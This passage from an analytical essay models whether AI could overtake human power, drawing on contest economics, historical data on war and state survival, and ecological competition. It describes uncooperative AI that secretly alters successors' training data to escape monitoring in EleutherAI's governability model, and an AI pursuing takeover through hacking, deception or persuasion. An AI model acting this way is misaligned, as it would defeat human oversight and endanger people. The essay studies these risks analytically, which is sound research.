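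He also considers an AI that designs its specialist to hand over whatever it acquires. He replies that the specialist could never be sure its job was finished, and since being switched off is irreversible, it would keep accumulating power just in case. This reply assumes that a superintelligence would be no better than humans at giving another AI a safe goal, but it might well be, since it is supposed to be far better than people at designing AI systems.

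Proposition 3 is also limited to what AIs would build. A company or an army could build a power-accumulating AI itself, for instance because it expected to control the AI. Aguirre thinks the competitors in the race to AGI are already making this mistake.

### One dimension without tipping

The jungle has no history, since agents take what they can and then stop. The tipping argument is about change over time, and a very simple model is enough to show that a single number for power can behave in quite different ways. Let *r* be the ratio of AI power to human power, so that the human share of the total is 1/(1 + *r*). In each period the ratio changes according to

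*r*(next) = *a* · *r*^*m*

If the two sides are equal now, the next ratio is *a*, so *a* can represent the AI's advantage in capability. The exponent *m* measures feedback, or how strongly the present ratio affects the next one. If *r* doubles, the next ratio rises by 41 per cent when *m* = 0.5, doubles when *m* = 1, and quadruples when *m* = 2.

The table uses *a* = 2 throughout. These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic, and nobody has estimated *a* or *m* for humans and AI.

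| *m* | Starting *r* | After 1 period | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 1.59 | 2.52 | 3.18 | Settles at 4 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 8.94 | 5.98 | 4.89 | Settles at 4 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Grows without limit |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.01 | Falls to 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Stays at 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 1.04 | 2.15 | 9.24 | Grows without limit |

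When *m* = 0.5, the ratio settles at 4 wherever it starts, and humans keep 20 per cent of the total. This is a stable equilibrium, even though the AI has an advantage and power is a single number. When *m* = 1, the ratio doubles every period and the human share shrinks towards zero. The earlier example, in which the AI's holding grew by 10 per cent a year and the human holding by 5 per cent, also has *m* = 1, with *a* of about 1.05.

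When *m* = 2, the outcome depends on whether the ratio starts above or below 0.5. If it starts at 0.6, the human share falls from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent in four periods, whereas the AI's share falls to almost nothing if the ratio starts at 0.4.

More generally, whenever *m* is not 1, the two sides are in balance at

*r*\* = *a*^(1/(1 − *m*))

This balance is stable if *m* is between 0 and 1, and unstable if *m* is greater than 1. So greater capability moves the balance, but feedback determines whether it is stable. Ecologists' model of two competing species likewise allows either coexistence or the loss of one species.

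A stable balance might still be very bad for humans. With *m* = 0.5, raising *a* from 2 to 10 moves the balance to *r* = 100, which leaves humans about 1 per cent of the power. If AI kept improving, *a* would keep rising, and the human share would keep shrinking even though the balance was stable at every moment. The human share can also be small when *m* is only slightly below 1. With *a* = 2 and *m* = 0.9, the balance is at *r* = 1,024, and humans have about 0.1 per cent.

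In this model, how large *a* must be for AI to overcome humanity's head start, as the tipping argument requires, depends on *m*. Suppose humans now hold 99 per cent of power. If *m* = 2, the knife-edge is at *r* = 1/*a*, so AI power grows relative to human power only if *a* is more than about 100. Otherwise, humans' early advantage lets them recover nearly everything. If *m* = 1, any *a* above 1 eventually gives the AI almost everything, and the head start only delays this.

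### Contests and the paradox of power

Economists who study conflict use a formula much like this one. In their contest models, two sides spend effort to win a prize, and greater effort brings a greater chance of winning. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* set out a common version, in which the odds that side 1 wins are

*p*₁/*p*₂ = λ(*u*/*v*)^γ

Here *u* is side 1's effort and *v* is side 2's. The number λ measures side 1's relative skill at fighting, since it gives the odds when both sides make the same effort. The exponent γ measures how decisive the conflict is. If the sides are equally skilled and side 1's effort is 60 while side 2's is 40, side 1 wins 60 per cent of the time when γ = 1, but 88 per cent of the time when γ = 5.

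This matches the ratio model exactly if both sides stake all their power in every period and each side's chance of winning becomes its share of power in the next period. On this interpretation, *a* is the AI's relative skill, *m* is the decisiveness of conflict, and the division of power tips if conflict is decisive enough for a small lead to produce a larger one.

The notes also give a version of the formula that uses the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio. If side 1 spends 3 and side 2 spends 1, then with γ = 1 side 1 wins 75 per cent of the time in the ratio version and 88 per cent in the difference version. If both sides then spend ten times as much, side 1 still wins 75 per cent of the time in the ratio version but is almost certain to win in the difference version. So economic growth that made humans and AI richer at the same rate might leave the balance of power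 unchanged or make the side that spends more almost certain to win, depending on which formula is closer to the truth.

The two sides in a conflict rarely commit all their resources to it, and this can let the weaker side gain on the stronger. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, observes that poorer or smaller contenders often improve their relative position, even though the strong might be expected to grow ever stronger. He argues that this happens because weaker contenders have good reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. He thinks this helps explain why politics can redistribute income from rich to poor.

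An example based on *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* shows how this happens. A rich nation with 900 units of resources and a poor one with 100 compete for a prize worth 100. If they are equally skilled and γ = 1, both spend 25 units, because beyond that point another unit of spending would add less than one unit to their expected winnings. Each therefore wins half the time and expects to gain 50 − 25 = 25. On average the rich nation ends with 925 and the poor one with 125, so the ratio between them falls from 9 to 7.4. The poor nation spends a quarter of its resources on the conflict, and the rich one less than 3 per cent.

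This result does not always hold. According to Hirshleifer, the richer side gains relative to the poorer one when decisiveness is high enough. A large gap in skill can have the same effect. If the rich nation is also the better fighter, its expected gain is λ² times the poor nation's, so it pulls further ahead when λ² is greater than the original ratio of resources, which in this example means a λ above 3. With λ = 5, the rich nation expects to gain about 69 units and the poor one about 3.

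The poor nation may also be unable to afford as much effort as it would like. If the prize is worth 1,000, the poor nation would want to spend 250 against an equally skilled rival, but it has only 100. It then expects to gain about 216, while the rich nation expects to gain about 468. If the prize is so large that both nations stake everything they have, the ratio of their wealth is the same after the conflict as before, and the paradox disappears. According to the notes, the original result is close to an assumption, because in the model a very poor nation can fight just as well as a very rich one. An AI system with more chips would probably also be better at planning, so its greater wealth would make it better at fighting.

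The paradox would currently favor the AI over humans. Humans currently hold nearly all the resources, so the AI would be the poorer contender, with reason to fight harder for each prize. The paradox would help humans only after they had become the poorer side, and by then the AI's greater skill might cancel that advantage.

Humans may also have more at stake than an AI. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues (2013) study Tullock contests in which the two sides can differ in strength, in how much they value the prize, and in bargaining power. People defending the land that feeds them would presumably value it more than an AI that wanted it for one more data centre. A model that describes each side only by its strength would leave out this difference.

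Both nations in the example would do better to split the prize evenly without fighting, which would give each of them 50 instead of an expected 25. But if one side spends nothing, the other can win the whole prize by spending a tiny amount, so a truce does not enforce itself. The same would apply to a partial arrangement between humans and AI that both sides preferred to conflict. Something else would have to deter cheating, such as a third party who could punish it.

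### EleutherAI's model of governability

The most detailed recent model of this kind concerns control over AI development. Published in 2026 by the AI research group EleutherAI, it describes what happens as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. It divides AI labour into cooperative and uncooperative pools. Labour is uncooperative if mature audits would flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to make later systems uncooperative too. For example, an AI might secretly alter a successor's training data to make the successor harder to monitor.

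The model keeps track of five quantities as AI labour grows:

- the uncooperative share of AI labour, *q*
- the amount of human labour relative to AI labour, *h*
- misbehaviour that people or cooperative AIs have documented but not fixed
- misbehaviour that they have fixed
- the accumulated ways in which misbehaviour can escape notice.

The last three determine *O*, the fraction of misbehaviour for which a fix exists. The amount of new uncooperative labour is then

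(1 − *O*) × [*k*(1 − *q* + *h*) + *cq*]

The term with *k* represents leakage, which is uncooperative AI that humans and cooperative AIs produce by accident. Their leakage rates can differ in the full model, but its central estimate uses the same rate for both. The term *cq* represents uncooperative labour reproducing itself. The share *q* moves towards the uncooperative fraction of all new labour. The model measures time by the growth of AI labour, not in years, so faster AI progress brings the same sequence of events sooner.

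EleutherAI based its central estimates partly on published data and partly on judgement.

| Quantity | Central estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative share today | 5% | Monitoring and tests find about 2.5%, and the modellers guess that they catch half |
| Human labour relative to AI labour today | 5 to 1 | A discounted version of the speed-ups that AI developers report |
| Leakage, *k* | 0.062 | The value that reproduces today's uncooperative share |
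| Reproduction of uncooperative labour, *c* | 1, the same as for cooperative labour | A starting assumption |
| Evasion compared with monitoring | 2 to 1 | A judgement that uncooperative AI would put more effort into hiding |
| Time for known misbehaviour to halve | About 4 months | Scores in five of Anthropic's reports on its models |
| Time for AI labour to double | 5 months | Trends in revenue, computing power and algorithms |

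With these values, AI labour overtakes human labour after about a year. About 1.4 years later, the uncooperative share passes 10 per cent, which EleutherAI treats somewhat arbitrarily as the threshold for high risk. The share eventually settles at about 25 per cent. When the modellers varied the uncertain values at random, only 35 per cent of the runs stayed below 10 per cent.

Changing the uncooperative share at the start makes no difference in the long run, because the share still ends up at about 25 per cent. In this respect the central case resembles the ratio model with *m* = 0.5. What matters is the strength of the forces that act all the way along. Any one of the following changes would be enough to keep the share below 10 per cent:

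- half as much leakage from AI labour
- uncooperative labour that reproduces about 30 per cent less well
- about three times as much monitoring
- fixing known problems about six times as fast.

However, EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a short introduction to the model, warns that small changes can tip the balance at 25 per cent into full takeover. An increase of about 4 per cent in *c* is enough. This is because holding uncooperative AI back depends on cooperative labour, since humans and cooperative AIs do the monitoring. As the uncooperative share rises, there is less monitoring and more deliberate evasion, so the fraction of misbehaviour that has a fix falls and the uncooperative share rises further.

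This model's main result is a single number, and the cooperative and uncooperative shares always add up to 100 per cent, but that number is not enough to predict what happens next. Suppose two worlds both start with an uncooperative share of 5 per cent and have the same other central values, except that fixes cover 28 per cent of misbehaviour in the first and 50 per cent in the second. In the first world, slightly more than 5 per cent of new AI labour is uncooperative, so the uncooperative share rises slowly. In the second, the figure is about 3.6 per cent, so the share falls.

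People trying to judge their own situation would have even less evidence, since they could see only the misbehaviour that monitoring caught. In the model, if the observed level is at or below today's when AI labour overtakes human labour, the chance of staying under the 10 per cent line rises from 35 to 60 per cent. But for every safe path there is a dangerous one on which observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the level on the safe path indefinitely.

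The uncooperative share also does not measure AI power over humans, because the model groups humans with cooperative AI, against uncooperative AI. Human labour stays fixed while AI labour grows, so the relative importance of human labour shrinks towards zero in every future, including the safe ones. EleutherAI assumes this for simplicity, so the decline is not evidence that humans will lose power.

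The forecasts deserve little weight. EleutherAI counts all of today's misbehaviour as if it could reproduce itself, although hardly any of it can. If only a tenth of it could, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5 per cent. On the other hand, the model doesn't account for a large uncooperative pool attacking or capturing the cooperative one, or for governments or companies responding to bad news by spending more on safety. It is therefore least reliable when the uncooperative share is large.

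In a future with almost no uncooperative AI, AI systems would do nearly all the work of building and monitoring AI. Even then, people would have real power, and not just luck in Barry's sense, only if they could still correct or replace those systems.

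## How well single measures of power predict outcomes between states

Political scientists have used single numbers to measure countries' power for more than fifty years, and they can check these scores against two centuries of wars. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes power as the foundational concept in international relations, but warns that its many dimensions make it hard to measure. Researchers usually add up a country's resources and use the total as a proxy for its power.

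### What the indices count

The most widely used index is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which is based on work that J. David Singer and two colleagues published in 1972. The current edition, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers 1816 to 2022. It has six indicators: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, total population and urban population. A country's score is its average share of the world total across the six. A country with 12 per cent of the world's military spending, 10 per cent of its military personnel, 20 per cent of its energy consumption, 24 per cent of its iron and steel production, and 6 per cent of both its total and urban population scores 0.13.

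All countries' CINC scores add up to 1, so one country's score can rise only if another's falls, even in a year when every country becomes richer and better armed. Using CINC to test whether power is zero-sum would therefore be circular.

Averaging shares also sets an exchange rate between forms of power. In the last version of the island example, Alder had five machines and seven council seats, and Birch had ten machines and three seats. The CINC method puts Alder ahead by 52 per cent to 48. With fifteen machines and ten seats on the island, one seat counts as much as one and a half machines. If the companies built fifteen more machines, a seat would count as much as three. These rates depend only on the total numbers of machines and seats, whether or not anyone has ever traded one for the other at those rates.

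Errors in the data can also distort the scores. A typing error in an early edition gave Russia about 15 million military personnel in 2000 instead of 1 million. Correcting that one entry cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

CINC would be a poor measure of the balance of power between humans and AI. If AI systems controlled all the world's military spending, energy and steel, while humans made up the whole population and supplied all the soldiers, the two sides would have equal scores.

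Three of the six indicators count people, which makes large, poor countries look strong. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley argues that people also use up resources, since a country has to feed, police and protect them before it can put any toward a rivalry. China lost the Opium Wars in the nineteenth century even though its gross domestic product (GDP) and defence budget were more than twice Britain's and it had an army of 800,000 against the 7,000 troops that Britain sent.

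Beckley proposes measuring a country's net resources by multiplying its GDP by its GDP per person, which comes to

GDP² / population

For a given GDP, a larger population lowers this score but raises a country's CINC score. With twice Britain's GDP and about fifteen times its population, China would score 2²/15, or roughly a quarter, of Britain's score.

*The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes another way to allow for these costs, which Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed in 2020. They measure a country's surplus domestic product, its GDP minus the minimum needed to keep its people alive. With either correction, AI would probably score higher than a human society with the same output. AI systems need electricity and replacement chips, but a human society must feed its children and old people, however little they produce.

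For most pairs of countries, the choice of measure makes little difference. According to the textbook chapter, the measures correlate strongly, and The American Interest's *What Is Power* (2009) reports that complex indices almost always rank countries in the same order as a single variable such as GDP or energy consumption. Different measures give different rankings for pairs like Britain and China, where one side has far more people and the other produces far more per person. This imbalance would be more extreme in a contest between humans and AI than in any war between countries.

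### How often the stronger side wins

Beckley finds that net resources predict the outcomes of great powers' wars and disputes over the past 200 years more accurately than gross measures do. His measure is still a single number, so this is evidence for choosing a single measure carefully, not for using several measures.

A very large lead in resources predicts victory fairly well but does not guarantee it. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied nearly 200 wars since 1800 in which one side had at least ten times the material power of the other, measured by population and armed forces. The stronger side won 71 per cent of them. In the contest formula with equally skilled sides, this implies a decisiveness of at most about 0.4, well below the value of 1 above which a lead reinforces itself. The low figure may only reflect how little of its strength the stronger side used.

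Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel's *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019) sets a harder test, using militarised disputes between states from 1816 to 2007, which range from threats of force to full-scale wars. Each dispute could end in victory for either side or a stalemate. Researchers usually predict the result from the capability ratio, which is one country's CINC score divided by the sum of both countries' scores.

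Carroll and Kenkel scored each forecast by the probability *p* it gave to the outcome that occurred, with a penalty of −ln *p*. A forecaster who gives a country a 10 per cent chance of victory incurs a penalty of 2.3 if it wins, while one who gives it a 40 per cent chance incurs a penalty of 0.9. Forecasts from the capability ratio were barely better than a baseline that gave every dispute the same odds, based on how often each outcome occurs.

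Carroll and Kenkel then trained a range of statistical models, from ordinary regression to neural networks, on the six components of CINC without averaging them first. They combined the models into one forecast, giving more weight to those that did better on disputes left out of their training. The combined forecast improved on guessing by about ten times as much as the capability ratio did. They also repeated 18 other studies of pairs of states, using their forecasts in place of the ratio, and the new models usually fitted the data better.

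Both forecasts used the same six components, so the improvement cannot have come from better data on resources. CINC lost information about who would win by weighting the components equally. The improvement does not prove that power has several dimensions, because some of it may have come from making better use of an overall lead, for instance by letting the same lead matter more in some ranges than in others. But Carroll and Kenkel's measure gives a number to each pair of countries rather than to each country, so it could represent a circle like the one among Alder, Birch and Cedar, which no ranking could do.

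The capability ratio predicts outcomes much less accurately here than material strength did in the wars Arreguín-Toft studied, partly because most militarised disputes end in stalemate and many involve countries of similar strength. Arreguín-Toft looked only at wars between very unequal sides.

All these tests may understate the importance of power because they leave out quarrels that never became disputes. If weak governments give way when everyone knows who would win, as the weak do in the jungle economy, then most recorded disputes are ones in which it was unclear who was stronger or something else made up for the difference. Even a perfect measure of strength might then predict the outcomes of few wars, because governments that trusted it would have settled the predictable conflicts without fighting.

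### Whether unequal sides fight

The chapter *The Balance of Power and War* studies how conflicts began between pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014. In its first analysis, the stronger a country is relative to another, the more likely it is to start a conflict with it, but the effect is small. A tenfold rise in the ratio of the two CINC scores raises the estimated odds of starting a conflict by about a fifth, while being neighbours multiplies the odds by about 23.

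In a second analysis, which ignores who started the conflict, unequal pairs are less likely to fight than equal ones. The chapter presents these results as a contradiction it cannot explain, but both could be true. Suppose two equal countries each start two conflicts with the other in a thousand years, for a total of four. If one country then becomes much stronger, it might start two and a half conflicts over the same length of time while the other starts only half a conflict, for a total of three. The stronger side would be more aggressive than before, but the pair would fight less because the weaker side had become more cautious. So if humans and AI had few open conflicts, that would not show that they were evenly matched.

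Hong, Morelli and Ogliari find that armed groups inside a country are about 30 per cent more likely to fight their government if they have a larger mismatch between their military and political power. They recommend that peace settlements try to reduce this mismatch, not just equalise political power. A single score could hide this mismatch, because a group with many soldiers and no voice in government might score the same as one with moderate military and political power.

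This is a problem for an arrangement in which humans hold political office while AI systems run the armies and factories. With several forms of power, each side could lead in one, but this division would also be a reason for conflict if the pattern holds for AI. The study concerns human groups, though, which usually want political power. An AI system that did not want it might not resent lacking it.

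### How the weaker side wins

Weak sides have become more successful over time. Arreguín-Toft divides his wars into four periods:

| Period | Wars won by the weaker side |
|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 12% |
| 1850–1899 | 21% |
| 1900–1949 | 35% |
| 1950–1998 | 55% |

One explanation for why stronger states sometimes lose wars, proposed by Andrew Mack in 1975, is that they have less at stake than their opponents. The United States could lose in Vietnam and remain a superpower, while its opponents were fighting for control of their own country. When a war drags on, the stronger side's public or leaders may decide that winning is not worth further fighting.

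Arreguín-Toft accepts that this happens, but he attributes the difference between wars that drag on and wars that end quickly to strategy. A direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by defeating its army, while an indirect strategy tries to destroy its will to fight. The stronger side can do the latter by deliberately attacking civilians, which he calls barbarism, and the weaker side usually does it through guerrilla warfare. The stronger side won 76 per cent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63 per cent of those in which one side used a direct strategy and the other an indirect one.

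For example, an army built to win battles cannot easily defeat guerrillas who avoid them. Arreguín-Toft thinks this explains much of the trend in the table, because after the Second World War the major powers prepared for fast conventional campaigns while many of their weaker opponents adopted guerrilla methods.

The weaker sides chose their strategies according to their circumstances. Guerrillas need places to hide and people willing to feed them, and a movement that has both may be stronger than its population and army size indicate. So the 63 per cent figure does not mean that every weak side could have improved its chances this much by changing strategy.

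Guerrilla victories over stronger states may be a poor guide to how humans would fare against a much more capable AI. Guerrillas win mainly by outlasting an opponent who can go home. An AI system might have no home to return to and no war-weary voters, and its drones and sensors might leave few places to hide. Arreguín-Toft's results also suggest that barbarism is often effective against guerrillas, and a system indifferent to human life would have little reason to avoid it.

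But AI would be the weaker side at first. An AI system that wanted to take power would probably avoid a conventional battle and use hacking, deception or persuasion against institutions built to stop armies. Given the historical record, a human lead in resources should not be very reassuring.

### How weak states survive

Survival is a better test of the tipping argument than victory, because a country can lose wars and continue to exist. If stronger states always gained power at the expense of weaker ones, small states would disappear.

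In *State Death* (2007), Tanisha Fazal studies how states cease to exist through conquest, occupation or merger. About half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, and between 1816 and 1945 a state died roughly every three years. Violent takeovers of whole states have become rare since 1945. The Correlates of War data now include Tuvalu, Nauru and Tonga, which have almost none of the world's military or industrial resources.

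Fazal finds that a state's survival depended partly on its location. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to disappear, because each rival feared that the other would take the territory first. Poland disappeared in the eighteenth century after Russia, Prussia and Austria divided it among themselves. If Fazal is right, competition between strong parties can endanger a weak one more than the strength of any single rival does. The same could be true of humans caught between rival AI systems, each of which might seize a power station to keep the other from getting it.

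She attributes the decline after 1945 to a norm against conquest, which the United States used its power to support. Nuclear weapons and the growing difficulty of ruling hostile populations may also have contributed. One state can remain far stronger than another for decades without absorbing it.

This is weaker evidence that humans would survive alongside AI than it might seem. Fazal argues that small states survived partly because a stronger state protected them from their neighbours. If every AI system were more capable than every human institution, any such protector for humans would have to be an AI. Surviving states also did not always govern themselves. Fazal argues that powerful countries increasingly replaced other countries' governments instead of annexing their territory, so counting the surviving states exaggerates how much power the weak kept.

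### The Indian princely states

British India contained one of the longest-lasting arrangements between very unequal parties. When British rule ended in 1947, more than 500 princely states still covered about two-fifths of the subcontinent. Their rulers collected taxes, ran courts and kept their titles. Britain controlled their foreign relations and defence, and the larger states had a British official, called a resident, who advised the ruler and could pressure him.

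Until the mid-nineteenth century, Indian rulers' loss of power to the British looked much like the slide that the tipping argument predicts. From 1798, Governor-General Richard Wellesley pushed Indian rulers into alliances under which they paid for British troops and gave up an independent foreign policy. A ruler who fell behind on the payments might have to surrender land, which left him with less revenue for later payments. Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856, annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, including Satara, Jhansi and Nagpur. He also annexed the large state of Awadh on the grounds that its ruler governed badly.

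Anger at the annexations helped cause a huge rebellion in 1857. Many princes stayed loyal or neutral, and some sent troops to help the British. In 1858 Queen Victoria announced that Britain wanted no more territory in India and would respect the princes' rights. The government soon let rulers without sons pass their states to adopted heirs, and it mostly stopped annexing states. In 1881 it returned Mysore to its royal family after fifty years of British administration.

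A change in relative strength can't explain this, because Britain was at least as dominant in India after the rebellion as before it. Annexation had provoked resistance, while loyal princes governed large areas cheaply and helped keep order. In the terms of the ratio model, each further gain now took more effort from the stronger side, so the division of power settled in the middle and stayed there for almost ninety years.

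Britain still decided how much the princes could keep. It removed the ruler of Baroda in 1875, and in 1926 the viceroy, Lord Reading, told the Nizam of Hyderabad, the most important prince, that no Indian ruler could claim to negotiate with Britain as an equal. The princes' positions were secure as long as they did not use them against Britain on anything it considered important.

The princes' share of power was stable only while the party above them found them useful. The arrangement ended in August 1947, when Britain left and its authority over them lapsed. In theory this made them independent, but they had no protector and most had little military power. By then nearly all the rulers whose states India wanted had signed agreements giving it control of defence, foreign affairs and communications. Hyderabad held out until the Indian army invaded in September 1948. India soon merged the states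 into its provinces or into new unions and guaranteed the former rulers payments, which it abolished in 1971.

It is unclear whether a far more capable AI would have a use for people, as Britain did for India's princes. Britain governed some 300 million Indians with only about a thousand senior civil servants. This shortage protected the princes, because Britain needed local rulers who knew their subjects and could command obedience. Humans might be useful to AI in this way during a transition, when people still run most institutions and would resist sudden changes. But an AI system can copy itself, and humans would lose this protection once there were enough copies to administer everything.

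### Conquest by small forces

The conquests of the sixteenth century suggest that a newcomer may not need a large lead in anything to win. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, discusses three conquerors who each began with a tiny fraction of the resources of the region he attacked. Pizarro had only 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor. Kokotajlo argues that the Europeans' technology and cunning were better than their opponents', but not hugely better, and that they knew little about the places they were invading. They were also divided, and Cortés had to fight another Spanish force in the middle of his campaign. Kokotajlo concludes that a small AI taking over under mildly favourable conditions is less implausible than people often think.

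An index of material resources would have predicted that the Aztecs and the Incas would win, so these cases count against CINC as much as guerrilla victories do. They also make it less reassuring that humans have been about as intelligent as their opponents throughout history. If a small advantage was sometimes enough to win a conflict between humans, a far larger one might be enough more often.

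The third case helps answer the objection that disease was the main cause of the Europeans' success. Afonso de Albuquerque governed Portugal's possessions in Asia from 1509 to 1515. The peoples around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans, so he had no help from epidemics. He still captured Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, three of the region's main trading ports, taking Malacca with little more than a thousand men.

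But Afonso did not take over the Indian Ocean world the way Cortés took over Mexico. He failed to capture Aden, which he needed to close the Red Sea to rival traders. The Portuguese made merchants buy passes to sail, while the large states of India and Persia kept their armies, farmland and nearly all their people. Portugal was far stronger at sea and far weaker on land, and for more than a century neither side could use its advantage to drive the other from both. The Portuguese never had enough soldiers to conquer the interior, but an AI system that could build its own soldiers might not face that limit.

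## Separate niches for humans and AI

Portugal and the large states of India and Persia could coexist partly because Portugal depended on maritime trade and the Asian states mainly on farmland. Ecologists would say that they had separate niches. A niche is the set of resources and activities that a side depends on and in which it can compete successfully. If humans and AI had separate niches, humans might keep some power without matching AI's capability. How far apart two niches must be depends on how unequal the competitors are.

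### Competitive exclusion

*The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Hardin, 1960) states that "complete competitors cannot coexist". If two populations live in the same place and occupy the same niche, and one multiplies even slightly faster, the other eventually dies out.

Hardin illustrates this by imagining a bank with only two depositors. It pays one of them 2 per cent interest and the other 2.01 per cent. Whenever their combined savings reach $2 million, the bank takes half, from each in proportion to what they hold. The limit represents the finite food and space in any environment. Eventually, the depositor with the higher rate has all the money. If the two start with equal savings, that depositor holds 99 per cent after about 47,000 years, or after about a century if the rates are 10 and 5 per cent.

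In the earlier growth-rate example, the human holding kept growing even as its share fell, because nothing limited the total. Hardin's bank does limit the total, so the losing depositor's savings shrink to nothing.

Hardin admits that experiments cannot refute the principle. When two similar species coexist, ecologists conclude that they must differ in some way nobody had noticed, and look for the difference. He thinks this is reasonable, because scientists test whole theories rather than single laws. But it means we can't use the principle to predict whether humans and AI would differ enough to coexist. We may not even be able to use it to predict which side would win. The biologist Thomas Park spent more than a decade putting two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always eliminated the other, but under some conditions the winner varied from trial to trial.

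*The Paradox of the Plankton* (Hutchinson, 1961) describes an apparent exception to the competitive exclusion principle. Many species of microscopic algae live together in open water and compete for the same few nutrients, which are very scarce in summer. The principle predicts that one species should replace all the others. But it applies only to systems that reach equilibrium, and many critics doubted that natural systems ever do.

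Changing conditions can allow species to coexist if each does well some of the time. This gives humans little reassurance, because steady progress in AI would always favour AI.

### How separate the niches must be

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed the standard model of two competing species. Here *H* is the size of the human population and *A* is the size of the AI population. Each has a carrying capacity, *K*ₕ or *K*ₐ, which is the size it would reach alone. The overlap α measures how much adding one unit of the other population slows a population's growth, compared with adding one unit of its own.

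d*H*/d*t* = *r*ₕ*H*[1 − (*H* + α*A*)/*K*ₕ]

d*A*/d*t* = *r*ₐ*A*[1 − (*A* + α*H*)/*K*ₐ]

The growth rates *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ affect how quickly things happen but not who survives.

Suppose the environment could support 10 units of AI or 1 unit of humans, and that AI has already grown to 10 units while only a few people are left. With α = 0.05, AI uses up 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 of the human capacity. The human population can then recover to about half the level it would reach alone, while the AI population falls by only about 0.25 per cent. With α = 0.1, AI uses up all of the human capacity, and humans die out.

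The ecologist Peter Chesson found a general form of this condition. As Chesson, in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, writes it, two species coexist if

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

Here ρ is the overlap between the two species' niches, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and κ is a species' average fitness, or how well it is adapted overall to the place where both live. For example, if the overlap is 2/3, one species must be more than 3/2 times as fit as the other to exclude it. In the example with humans and AI, ρ equals α and the fitness ratio is the ratio of their capacities. For the two to coexist, AI's advantage of 10 must be less than 1/α, so α must be below 0.1.

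In the model Chesson uses, a species' fitness depends on the resources it can harvest minus the amount it needs to maintain itself. Beckley's measure of national power similarly subtracts the cost of supporting a population. AI might therefore have a large advantage over people if it needed much less upkeep, even if it were no better at obtaining resources.

The table shows the human population as a percentage of the level it would reach alone.

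| Overlap, α | AI capacity 10 times human | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 99.5% | 95% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 90% | Dies out |
| 0.005 | 95% | 50% | Dies out |
| 0.05 | 50% | Dies out | Dies out |
| 0.1 | Dies out | Dies out | Dies out |

The separation that humans need grows in proportion to the gap in capacity. If AI's capacity is 1,000 times that of humans, the overlap must be below 0.001. A niche can look safe for years and then fail quickly. Suppose the overlap is exactly 0.001, AI's capacity starts equal to that of humans and doubles every year, and both populations adjust immediately. After seven years, humans are still at 87 per cent of the level they would have without AI. After nine years they are at 49 per cent, and after ten they have died out.

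The Lotka–Volterra model complicates the ratio model's conclusion that, when feedback is weak, humans keep some share of power however large AI's advantage becomes. In the Lotka–Volterra model, a balance requires each side to limit its own growth more than the other's. A large enough gap in capacity makes a balance impossible because AI leaves too few resources to support even a few people.

The overlap, α, can be more than 1 if the two sides attack each other as well as using the same resources. If α is above 10, each unit of humans holds AI back more than ten times as much as another unit of AI would. In the example, whichever side is already established then keeps the other out, so humans' head start would protect them. If α is between 0.1 and 10, AI wins even if it starts from almost nothing.

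### Ways to keep a niche

*Mechanisms of Maintenance of Species Diversity* (2000), also by Chesson, distinguishes two processes that help species coexist. Equalising mechanisms reduce the difference in fitness between species, and stabilising mechanisms make each species limit itself more than it limits its competitors, for instance by reducing niche overlap. A predator that mainly eats the stronger competitor can have an equalising effect, because that species must then harvest more to replace its losses. A heavy tax on the electricity that AI uses might have a similar effect, but only if someone could still collect it.

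The overlap would be small if AI had narrow goals, as in Bales's example of a system that advises on a single share trade. People could also try to reduce the overlap by giving AI its own land and power stations. But Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, show that overlap and fitness almost always change together, so a change that improves one can make the other worse.

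For instance, suppose that AI with a capacity of 10 and an overlap of 0.05 starts building solar-powered data centres in orbit. The overlap falls to 0.01 because most AI no longer needs anything on Earth, but AI's capacity rises to 200. AI used up half of the human capacity before the change (10 × 0.05), but would now use up twice that capacity (200 × 0.01), so humans die out. The resource that only AI can use supports such a large AI population that its total use of Earth rises, even though most of that population uses nothing there. Moving AI elsewhere helps humans only if AI's total use of the things humans need falls.

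A model with two populations also treats all AI as one competitor. Song and colleagues note that when there are more than two species, more of them may die out after each newcomer arrives, even if every species could recover from low numbers when the others were established. Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018) warn in *Chesson's coexistence theory* that the theory usually can't be applied to communities with many species. A niche that was safe from each AI system separately might not be safe from all of them together.

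### Comparative advantage

The Lotka–Volterra equations for competitors leave out trade. In an economy, people can make a living by supplying a stronger party with something it wants. The theory of comparative advantage explains why this can work even if that party is better at producing everything.

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or make 10 meals, while a person can write 1 report or make 2 meals. The AI is faster at both, but it gives up 10 reports for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only half a report. Both therefore gain if the person specialises in meals and trades them to the AI for 4 reports each. The AI gets each meal for 4 reports instead of 10, and the person gets 4 reports for half an hour's work instead of four hours'.

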